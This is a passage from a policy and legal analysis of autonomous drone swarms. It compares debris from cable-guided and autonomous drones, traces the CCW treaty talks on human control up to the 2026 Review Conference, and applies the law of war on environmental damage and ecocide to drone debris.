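None of these estimates and studies measured the environmental effect of a real swarm, so the effect of replacing cable-guided drones with autonomous ones has to be calculated. The illustrative calculation below assumes that each cable-guided drone carries L3Harris's 10-kilometre pack and that both types are otherwise the same. It uses *m* for the combined weight, in kilograms, of each drone's airframe, battery and charge, because these weights vary widely and lack a reliable source.

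| Debris | 1,000 cable-guided drones | 1,000 autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes, batteries and charges | 1,000 × *m* kg | 1,000 × *m* kg |
| Cable | 685 kg, up to 10,000 km long | None |
| Spool housings | 165 kg | None |
| Computers for recognising targets | None | 1,000, weight not included |

Autonomy reduces debris by 850 kilograms per thousand drones. The army would cancel this reduction by using 850 ÷ *m* extra drones per thousand, where *m* is the mass of each drone in kilograms. If each drone weighs 4 kilograms, for example, 213 extra drones would cancel it, an increase of about 21%. With heavier drones, it would take fewer.

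The number of drones an army needs depends on how often they hit. At a success rate of 45%, a thousand cable-guided drones hit 450 targets and leave 4,850 kilograms of debris, if *m* is again 4. The same trainer estimates a success rate of 70 to 80% for radio-controlled drones with experienced pilots. If autonomous drones matched that, at 75%, an army would need 600 of them to hit the same 450 targets, and they would leave 2,400 kilograms. At 30%, it would need 1,500, which would leave 6,000 kilograms. Autonomous drones could therefore leave either less debris than cable-guided drones or more, because reliable hit rates for them in combat are not public. An army might also attack more targets because it no longer needs a pilot for each drone.

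Weight is a poor measure of harm here because the cable, which makes up about 14% of the debris in this example, is the part that traps birds. It may also make the rest of the debris more dangerous to remove. The American Ceramic Society cites a Ukrainian report that strands can catch on ammunition and look like tripwires, so clearance teams would have to check each one. Autonomous drones without cables would avoid both problems but still leave batteries, metals and unexploded charges, and using more drones would leave more of them.

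It would also remove the link that lets a pilot see the target and turn away. Armies may accept that loss for reasons unrelated to wildlife. In 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable*, a Ukrainian soldier says that a 50-kilometre spool used to cost $300 and now costs $2,500. Roy Gardiner, an analyst quoted in the same article, expects the shortage to speed up the move to drones that are at least partly autonomous.

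Satellite control, like autonomous targeting, removes the need for a fibre-optic cable, but it still lets a pilot call off the attack. Gardiner says that Ukraine has begun to control more attack drones through Starlink satellites, which Russia cannot practically jam, and that the antenna lost in each attack now costs less than the longest spools of cable. Such a drone leaves behind an antenna instead of kilometres of fibre.

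## Treaty talks and national policy on human control

No treaty specifically regulates swarms or autonomous weapons. The general law of war covers both, and even states that oppose new rules accept this. States disagree about whether that law is specific enough about the control a person must keep over a weapon that finds its own targets.

### What the law already requires of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of international wars. Russia, China, Britain and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not, but an attacker's basic duties are also part of customary law, which binds every state. These duties fall on the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it.

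Suppose a commander approves a single attack by 50 armed drones on army vehicles in a farming district of 100 square kilometres. The drones have 40 minutes to find the vehicles, and they divide the targets among themselves.

Under the duty of distinction, the commander may attack only fighters and military objectives, with weapons that can be aimed at them. The protocol also forbids bombarding a town as if several clearly separate military targets in it were one. An order to saturate half a village with drones would break that rule, as it would with artillery, but an order to find and hit individual vehicles would not, provided the drones can recognise them. The law sets no acceptable error rate, and the chance of at least one error rises with the number of strikes. If 98% of the objects the software identifies as army vehicles are correctly identified, and its mistakes are independent, 50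 strikes have a 64% chance of hitting at least one wrong object. Drones with identical software may also all make the same mistake at once.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the commander expects the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. For a swarm, the judgement can depend on whether an order to strike fifty targets counts as one attack or fifty. When Britain and several other states joined the protocol, they declared that they would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole. A commander could then weigh the destruction of 49 tanks in open fields against the deaths of a family living beside the fiftieth, even though the strike on the fiftieth tank might be plainly excessive on its own. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that a person must make this judgement at the time of a specific attack, not long before. The protocol doesn't set a time limit, so this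 is an interpretation, but it is a sensible one for a district where people move about.

The duty to take precautions does more to limit a swarm. The commander must do everything feasible to verify the targets, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend a strike that turns out to be unlawful. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, one person needs 25 minutes to check 50 vehicles. That fits into a 40-minute attack if the drones find the vehicles at a steady pace and the radio link works, so the law may well require the commander to check each one. If the drones find all 50 in the first ten minutes, a new target appears every 12 seconds, and the commander could argue that checking each one was not feasible. That argument is weaker if the army could have sent ten drones at a time, because the army's own choice left the commander too little time.

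Parties to the protocol must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. A review of one drone would miss errors that spread between drones, so reviewers need test results from swarms as large as those the military plans to use. It is unsettled how much a software update must change a weapon before the weapon needs another review.

### The talks from 2014 to September 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016, the convention's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them. In 2023 they asked the group to write a "set of elements of an instrument" but left open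 whether it would be binding.

The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, which has 128 members. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority cannot start negotiations if one member objects.

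### The Seventh Review Conference

The members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. On Friday the "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed.

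The decision that remained was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Under the draft final document, as the legal news site Jurist describes it, the experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, a choice states put off until the drafting ends.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". It is a step forward in that the experts must now write an instrument, whereas previously they had to list elements for one. But any member can still block the wording, and can block the instrument again when states decide whether to make it binding. Løvold concludes that states wanting legal rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and produced strong treaties that the United States and Russia never joined.

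The campaign's mid-conference count also needs careful reading. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters in its headline, while Jurist describes the same states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A state that is open to negotiations may still want weak rules.

### Why states disagree

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records Russia's position at a preparatory meeting in September. Its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons because international humanitarian law, the law of war, already applies in full. He also said that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia agrees that people must control them but wants each state to decide how.

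The United States prefers non-binding norms. Its delegate told the same meeting that the experts needed more sessions each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions, to work out how existing rules apply. The delegate also wanted states to share information about their practice, because the technology is changing quickly. This position is more constructive than Russia's, but it could also prolong the talks for years without producing an obligation.

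Israel opposed setting a timetable for a binding instrument, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Israel has long argued in Geneva that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons may be more precise than older ones. Türkiye also rejects a binding instrument. India wants more time for discussion and wants rules that do not stigmatise new technology.

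States that want a treaty argue that the law of war was written for human decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push in November. Austria's delegate said in September that separate national approaches could undermine international law and that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Supporters also worry about accountability. The experts' chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters (carried by ThePrint) that some states see gaps in rules that place duties on people and governments, not machines.

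The argument that existing law suffices is partly right in the case of the 50 drones. The commander already has to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, weigh the harm and take precautions. But two armies could interpret those duties differently in good faith, with one checking every target and the other approving only the area and the type of vehicle. A treaty could settle which interpretation is right. It probably wouldn't change what Russia does if Russia stays out, but it would still bind the many other states that are buying drones.

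### Testing the draft on 50 drones

The experts' *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 contains the most concrete control measures. It does not mention swarms or the natural environment, which other treaties protect. It can still cover a swarm because it describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of "one or more weapons and technological components", so fifty drones that share data could count as one system.

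The draft's central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and it lists measures that states "should" take to ensure this. The table shows how these measures, and a separate ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, apply to the commander's single approval.

| Requirement in the December draft | Does the 50-drone attack meet it? | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
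| A person assesses the legal obligations, within a chain of command | Yes, if the commander does so before launch | Whether one assessment can cover 50 targets |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Yes: army vehicles, 40 minutes, 100 square kilometres, 50 strikes | How high the limits may be |
| The system cannot significantly change the mission's parameters without a person | Probably, if the drones swap only permitted targets | Whether swapping targets is a significant change |
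| Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Yes, with a 40-minute timer | Whether anyone must be able to recall the drones |
| A defined perimeter, and military targets only | Yes, if the sensors work | What to do about civilians inside the perimeter |
| Users can anticipate and limit the effects, as the law requires | Uncertain | How precisely they must foresee each strike |

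The attack passes nearly every test because the draft requires limits without setting any. A commander with 500 drones could write "500 strikes" and still comply. The limits are still useful because someone must choose a number and an area before launch, and an investigator could later ask why the commander chose them. But the draft does not limit how many machines one person may direct, or require enough time to check each target.

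The word "or" in the deactivation clause is important if an enemy jams the radio, because it lets an army comply by fitting a timer and giving up any means of recall. A drone that picks out a school bus after five minutes could then still attack it. A recall order may also arrive too late. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2025 that the value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to use it. If three of the 50 drones miss the order, it is unclear whether the army has deactivated the weapon in time.

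The last row of the table is the hardest requirement to meet, because the draft prohibits using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Whether the 50 drones meet it depends on how well fixed limits on each drone can contain the swarm's emergent behaviour.

### What changed before the experts finished

In 2026, the experts replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Italy's delegate later described the agreed concept as judgement and control that people exercise "directly or indirectly".

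The word "indirectly" matters for swarms. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* shows that the chair had earlier asked states whether a person could exercise control before the system selects a target. If that is possible, the commander's approval before launch may be all the control that the 50 drones need. Türkiye stated for the record on 4 September that it does not read the text as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

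The definition is also open to interpretation. In den Bosch explained that an attack on a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a category from which the weapon picks individual targets (United Nations transcript of 4 September). If the commander points to a column of 30 trucks on a road and the drones only divide the trucks among themselves, people have selected the targets. If the commander approves "army vehicles in the district", the drones select the targets, and the attack involves an autonomous weapon. But In den Bosch also said that a system's capabilities matter, not its purpose. This leaves it unclear whether the definition would still cover a swarm that can hunt by category when its commander points to a single column.

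Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the final report. The experts removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing traceability matters especially for swarms because their records are harder to piece together after an attack. France's delegate named other missing subjects, including limits on a system changing its own mission parameters and legal reviews of modified weapons. If a company sent retrained recognition software to 50 drones overnight, the elements would offer little guidance on whether lawyers must review it first.

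### The Red Cross's proposed limits

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the July draft but asked for two additions that would restrict what the weapons may attack.

One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target description represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapon would have to recognise civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects from attack. The ICRC also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

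The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Ordinary objects can become lawful targets because of how people use them, but they can also lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July draft did not.

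These rules would change the 50-drone attack more than anything in the December draft would. The drones could attack tanks but not soldiers on foot, and the commander would have to remove requisitioned buses and pickup trucks from the target list. That would be a serious restriction in Ukraine, where both armies use civilian vehicles. The restriction would apply only where the machine selects the target, so a pilot could still attack a truck. It would not protect a farmer standing beside a tank, so the ICRC's other limits, such as those on area and duration, would still matter.

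### National policies

The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, an internal order the department can change without a treaty or new law. Sari (2026) cites the version of 25 January 2023 in a legal paper, so that version appears to have still been in force this year. The Pentagon has also set up a working group on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, and the rules may change.

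The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in urgent cases. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt from review. The 50 drones could therefore reach the field with less scrutiny if they only divide up a column the commander has chosen than if they find the vehicles themselves. The word "appropriate" is flexible enough to allow one approval for all 50 drones, but the officials could reject a swarm that has failed its tests.

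The policy Britain's defence ministry set out in 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits beforehand, and the commander's approval could also meet the standard. Britain has argued that existing law is sufficient, and it did not back an appeal by 50 states in October for a strict negotiating mandate. At the September meeting, its delegate supported further work within the CCW that could "command broad support".

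China says it favours banning unacceptable autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. Under the criteria it gave the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, such a weapon must be lethal, operate without any human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and evolve by learning beyond what people expect. Almost no army would want such a weapon. A working off switch would take the 50 drones outside the ban. In September, China's delegate supported developing rules within the CCW by consensus.

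Ukraine has been more willing to buy autonomous weapons than to restrict them, and it has tested drones that find their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous attack drones were a logical next step. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Ukraine must still review such drones and take feasible precautions when it uses them. Jamming and a shortage of troops give its soldiers strong reasons to want autonomy, but they are also fighting where their own civilians live.

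### Opinion surveys

Most people in published surveys dislike weapons that choose their own targets. An Ipsos poll for the Stop Killer Robots campaign in late 2020 found that 61% of respondents across 28 countries opposed their use in war and 21% supported it. However, Michael Horowitz found in a 2016 study that Americans objected less when the weapons would protect American troops. Evidence from the armed forces is thinner, but Australian officer cadets surveyed by Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt were less willing to serve alongside armed robots that made decisions more independently. The Ipsos question did not mention swarms or how many machines one person should direct, so it is unclear whether people who object to a machine choosing a target would also object to 50 drones attacking targets that a person chose.

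## The law on environmental damage in war, applied to swarms

The main treaty rules that protect nature in war date from the 1970s, when governments were thinking of defoliated forests and artificial storms, and none of them mentions drones. Lawyers appear to have published nothing on drone debris, so anyone assessing its legal status has to reason from the treaties and older cases.

### The rules and whom they bind

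Under Article 35(3) of Additional Protocol I, an army may not use a weapon or tactic if it intends "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment, or if people may expect such damage to result. Article 55(1) opens with a broader duty to take care to protect the environment from such damage, then repeats the ban with an emphasis on people's health and survival. Hulme, in *Taking care to protect the environment against damage*, reads the ban as only one example of what this duty requires and points out that lawyers often overlook the duty. The ICRC takes "natural environment" to include wildlife, soil, water and natural elements that people have shaped, so farmland and planted forests should count.

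The two articles bind the protocol's parties, including Russia and Ukraine. The ICRC's *Guidelines on the Protection of the Natural Environment in Armed Conflict* (2020) state that the ban is also customary law. *Protecting the environment in armed conflict* (2023) explains that the United States rejects that view. The Pentagon, which is buying small drones in very large numbers, therefore does not consider itself bound by the ban. The ICRC accepts that the United States appears to be a "persistent objector", a state that is exempt from a customary rule because it has consistently opposed it.

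The 1976 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) prohibits its parties from changing the environment as a weapon against one another. It covers only the deliberate manipulation of natural processes, such as seeding clouds to cause rain or spraying herbicides to upset a region's ecological balance. Russia, Ukraine and the United States are all parties.

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes individuals liable for launching an attack knowing that it will cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. A prosecutor must therefore prove knowledge and excess in addition to the protocol's whole threshold. This crime exists only in wars between states. Russia and the United States have not joined the court, but it can try crimes committed in Ukraine, which became a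 member in 2025. Ukraine declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes allegedly committed by its own nationals.

The ICRC's guidelines are not binding in themselves, but many of their 32 rules and recommendations restate binding law. The same is true of the 27 principles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2022. The UN General Assembly's *Protection of the environment in relation to armed conflicts* (2022) took note of the principles and described those that go beyond existing law as recommendations.

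### How much damage the threshold requires

Protocol I requires all three kinds of damage, whereas the 1976 convention requires only one. Negotiators agreed on definitions for the convention but not for the protocol. *Protection of the natural environment under IHL* (2023), an overview by the guidelines' co-authors, treats the meaning of the protocol's threshold as one of the main legal questions in the field.

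| Condition | 1976 convention | ICRC's reading of Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread | Several hundred square kilometres | Several hundred square kilometres |
| Long-lasting or long-term | Months, or about a season | Years, possibly 10 to 30 |
| Severe | Serious or significant harm to people's lives, to nature, to the economy or to other assets | Large-scale disruption of an ecosystem, or large-scale harm to people's health or survival |

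Some of the protocol's negotiators thought "long-term" meant at least 20 or 30 years. They also agreed that ordinary shelling would not normally reach the threshold. The threshold is high because the ban is absolute, so an army cannot plead military necessity for damage that reaches it.

Past cases show how high the threshold is. During the negotiations, delegates cited the spraying of about 25,000 square kilometres of South Vietnam with herbicides. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, burning oil wells left soot on more than half of Kuwait, roughly 8,000 square kilometres. According to Britain's military manual, this damage would probably have been widespread and severe enough, had the protocol applied. A committee that examined NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia found serious pollution at several sites but concluded that it fell short of the threshold. A claims commission reached the same conclusion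 about the trees, resin plants and terraces Ethiopia lost in its war with Eritrea.

### Cable and batteries, condition by condition

The 1976 convention does not cover drone debris in any quantity, because a pilot who leaves cable in a forest is not manipulating a natural process. Its lower threshold for damage is therefore useful here only for comparison.

Debris could meet the time condition. Cable easily lasts a season, which would satisfy the convention. The protocol, though, requires the damage itself to last. Glass fibre may survive for centuries, but it no longer traps owls once it has broken up or sunk into leaf litter. Metals from a leaking battery do not decay, so they are more likely to qualify where they reach soil or water. The ICRC accepts a substance's persistence in nature as a factor in deciding whether damage is long-term.

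Whether the damage is widespread depends on which area is measured. The Antypenkos estimate that there are 10.9 million kilometres of cable. At a quarter of a millimetre thick, the strands would cover less than 3 square kilometres if laid side by side, but a boundary around all the land they cross could enclose thousands of square kilometres. The legal test concerns the area where people should expect damage, which here means the places where cable is dense enough to trap animals or keep them out. That area lies somewhere between the two figures. Soldiers described dozens of square kilometres like this in Serebryansky Forest, and it would take roughly ten such forests to reach several hundred square kilometres. A single battery contaminates a much smaller area unless its metals get into groundwater.

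Nobody has measured how severe the damage from cable is, and a court could not find it severe on the present evidence. The confirmed victims are individual birds, and harm to them falls far short of disrupting an ecosystem. Moreland raises the more serious possibility that cable could fence animals off from good habitat. He quotes Charlie Russell, who studied the migrating eagles, as expecting the cable to endanger threatened birds and bats "for years to come". Evidence that cable was causing a threatened species to decline would greatly strengthen the case for severity, because the ICRC considers damage more likely to be severe when it affects endangered species or fragile ecosystems.

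A field survey could change that by supplying evidence about the past and by affecting what the ban covers in future. The ban applies to damage that people "may" expect, and expectations depend on what scientists know. An army that first used fibre-optic drones in 2024 could say that nobody had warned it of lasting harm. An army could no longer say this if it kept using them on the same scale after a survey had found such harm.

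### Thousands of small attacks

The drafters of these rules did not have in mind damage that accumulates the way drone debris does. Each flight adds one strand of cable and one wreck, so the pilot correctly expects trivial damage, and no commander ever decides to cover a forest in cable. The Rome Statute fits this pattern especially badly because its crime is launching "an attack", while the damage builds up over many flights. Germany's military manual adds a further difficulty by describing prohibited damage as that which "significantly exceeds normal combat damage", because drone wrecks become normal if every battlefield is full of them.

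The ICRC, by contrast, reads the protocol as covering cumulative effects, so that damage to many small areas can add up to widespread damage. It cites as precedent assessments of the Gulf War that treated separate oil spills as a single operation. The protocol's wording supports this reading, because Article 35(3) restricts methods and means of warfare, not single attacks. A defence ministry that orders several hundred thousand fibre-optic drones can foresee the total amount of cable, even though an individual pilot cannot.

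This is the better reading of the protocol, though it would be harder to use against an individual in a criminal court. It also leaves a problem of attribution, because two armies have been laying cable across the same land for years, whereas one army caused the Gulf War spills within weeks. It is unclear whether each army's share of the damage would have to cross the threshold by itself.

Swarms would make it easier to add up the damage from individual drones, since one commander could launch a thousand with one order and foresee the total. But at 4 kilograms each, those drones would leave about 4 tonnes of debris, still far below the legal threshold. A case against an army would have to count the damage from the whole campaign.

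### Nature as a civilian object

Damage below the threshold can still be illegal. Under the general law of attack, every part of nature is a civilian object unless it has become a military objective. A patch of woodland may become one if it hides troops. Commanders must not launch an attack if they expect the damage to nature to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The ICRC's example is burning down an entire forest to destroy one small, unimportant enemy camp. Damage in an uninhabited desert counts for much less than damage to a reservoir that villagers drink from. Commanders must also consider indirect effects that they can reasonably foresee, such as untreated sewage polluting a river after an attack cuts the power to a treatment plant.

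This proportionality rule does little to limit debris, since the harm from a strand of cable will hardly ever be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying a tank. It matters much more for the fires and spills that drones cause. For example, an attack on a fuel truck may be lawful on bare ground but unlawful beside a village's only well.

The duty to take precautions is broader because it requires "constant care" in military operations generally, not just in attacks, so it covers a drone's flight as well as its strike. If drones can avoid a nature reserve without military disadvantage, the planner should send them around it. The ICRC maintains that scientific uncertainty does not excuse a commander from taking precautions, so the lack of research on cable does not justify ignoring it.

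Precautions that protect the environment can conflict with those that protect civilians. A drone's control cable litters the forest, but it also lets the pilot turn the drone away if civilians approach the target. The law protects both people and nature, and a commander who kept the cable to spare civilians would have a good legal argument.

### Who weighs the damage when software picks the route

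Suppose a planner sends 30 drones to destroy fuel trucks in a district with pine forests. The drones have three hours to do this, and their software chooses the routes and the moment of each strike. The air is calm at launch, but two hours later a strong wind is blowing, and one drone finds a truck parked under the trees.

The wind could change whether the attack is lawful, because weather strongly affects how far a fire spreads, as the drone fires in Zhytomyr and near Chornobyl showed. The planner weighed the damage expected on a still day, so that assessment is now out of date.

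The operator could reconsider only with a working link, a warning about the wind and enough time to check where the truck is. Someone watching 30 icons may have none of these. The software could cancel the attack if an engineer had given it a map of the forest and a wind limit, but it would be applying a rule that people had set earlier, without a fresh judgement about whether the damage was excessive. Quite possibly, then, nobody makes that judgement when it matters.

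That would be a failure by people, not a gap in the law, because planners and commanders cannot pass their duty to assess an attack to a program. An advance assessment can be enough if it covers the worst conditions the swarm might meet. If it does not, the planner has to shorten the mission, exclude the forest or keep someone able to call off the strikes. The ICRC suggests that planners consult the World Heritage List and conservation databases before attacking near fragile areas. Planners could also load the areas listed there into a swarm as no-strike zones. This works well for fixed locations but less well for changing conditions such as weather, nesting seasons and river levels.

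### Environmental reviews of new weapons

Parties to Protocol I must consider the environment when they review a new weapon, including one they buy from abroad. The ICRC lists questions for reviewers: whether adequate scientific studies exist, what damage to expect, how long it would last and whether anyone could practically reverse it. In 2024, nobody could have answered most of these questions for fibre-optic drones. The lack of answers would not have made the weapon illegal, but it should have led to precautions, such as recording where the cable fell.

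States rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russia or Ukraine asked these questions. Reviewers who examine a single drone would miss the litter that builds up when many are used, so they need to know how many the army plans to use and over what area. The obligation to review covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, which gives reviewers a legal basis for asking.

### Clearance and compensation

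A wrecked drone's live warhead falls under different rules from the battery beside it. The warhead is an explosive remnant of war under Protocol V to the CCW, adopted in 2003, whose parties include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Armies must record, as far as practicable, what types of explosive weapons they used and where, and share this information after the fighting. Whoever controls the land must then clear it, and other parties must help if they can.

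Swarms could make these records better or worse. Drones that report their positions until impact would give clearance teams a useful map. If drones choose their own targets while out of contact, the army may not know where the unexploded drones are.

Protocol V does not require anyone to remove cable or batteries. The International Law Commission's Principle 26 comes closer, because it covers "toxic or other hazardous remnants of war" that damage or threaten the environment. A leaking battery fits that description, and cable that traps animals probably does too. But the parties need only "seek" to remove such remnants or make them harmless, and the principle is not part of a treaty. The duty also falls on whichever party has jurisdiction or control over the remnants, so Ukraine could end up clearing Russian cable. Clearance can itself damage the environment, since teams strip vegetation and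 may contaminate soil when they blow up explosives on site.

Under Principle 9, a state that breaks international law must fully repair the resulting damage, including damage to nature itself. The law of war gives no claim for debris left by a lawful drone attack. *The international responsibility of a belligerent State* examines which body of law should govern claims for environmental damage that crosses borders, and the choice also affects claims for damage within a country. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for environmental damage resulting from its unlawful invasion of Kuwait, so claimants did not have to show that each act broke the law of war. On the same basis, Ukraine could claim for cable left by Russian attacks that complied with the law of war, because the invasion itself was unlawful.

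A claimant would still have to prove whose cable it was, which is hard when both armies use similar fibre in the same woods. When nobody can identify the source of damage, Principle 25 recommends that states make sure it does not go unrepaired, and suggests special compensation funds. A fund would suit cable damage better than thousands of separate claims, but no state has to contribute to one.

### Ecocide

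Campaigners want a new international crime with a lower threshold. Stop Ecocide International's *Legal definition of ecocide drafted by Independent Expert Panel* (2021) defines ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed with knowledge of a substantial likelihood of severe damage that is either widespread or long-term. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding the crime to the Rome Statute in September 2024, and the Democratic Republic of Congo later supported the proposal. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority of the member states, followed by ratifications, according to The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*.

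The change would be of limited help in prosecuting damage from drone debris. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that the damage was both widespread and long-term, but they would still have to prove that it was severe, for which there is the least evidence. They would also have to show that the accused knew severe damage was substantially likely.

Killean, Lentz and colleagues (2026) debate in *Ecocide Question* whether the definition is too broad or vague, what gaps it leaves, and whether it suits the ICC. The objection that it is vague has some merit, because the panel defines "long-term" damage as irreversible or beyond natural recovery "within a reasonable period of time", which could mean five years or fifty.

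The definition is also hard to apply in wartime. An act is "wanton" if it shows reckless disregard for damage clearly excessive compared with the expected "social and economic benefits", and military advantage is neither. *Can Lawful Military Operations Constitute Ecocide?* (Bogensberger, 2026) examines this problem by comparing the panel's definition with the ICC prosecutor's policy. On the definition's wording alone, a lawful operation could be ecocide, because an act need only be unlawful or wanton, not both. Armed forces could reasonably object that a commander who had followed the law of war might still face prosecution.

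Some countries have moved to criminalise ecocide before the ICC has. Belgium's ecocide law took effect on 1 September 2026, and Croatia's government approved a bill the same month, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. Russia and Ukraine have had the crime in their own codes for more than twenty years. The definition common to former Soviet states covers mass destruction of plants and animals, poisoning of air or water, and other acts that could cause an "ecological catastrophe". Drone litter is unlikely to be severe enough to meet this definition.

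*Criminalising Catastrophe* (Mehta, 2026) discusses a rival proposal to make "environmental destruction" a crime against humanity. Such crimes must form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so the proposal would hardly cover debris from drones aimed at soldiers.
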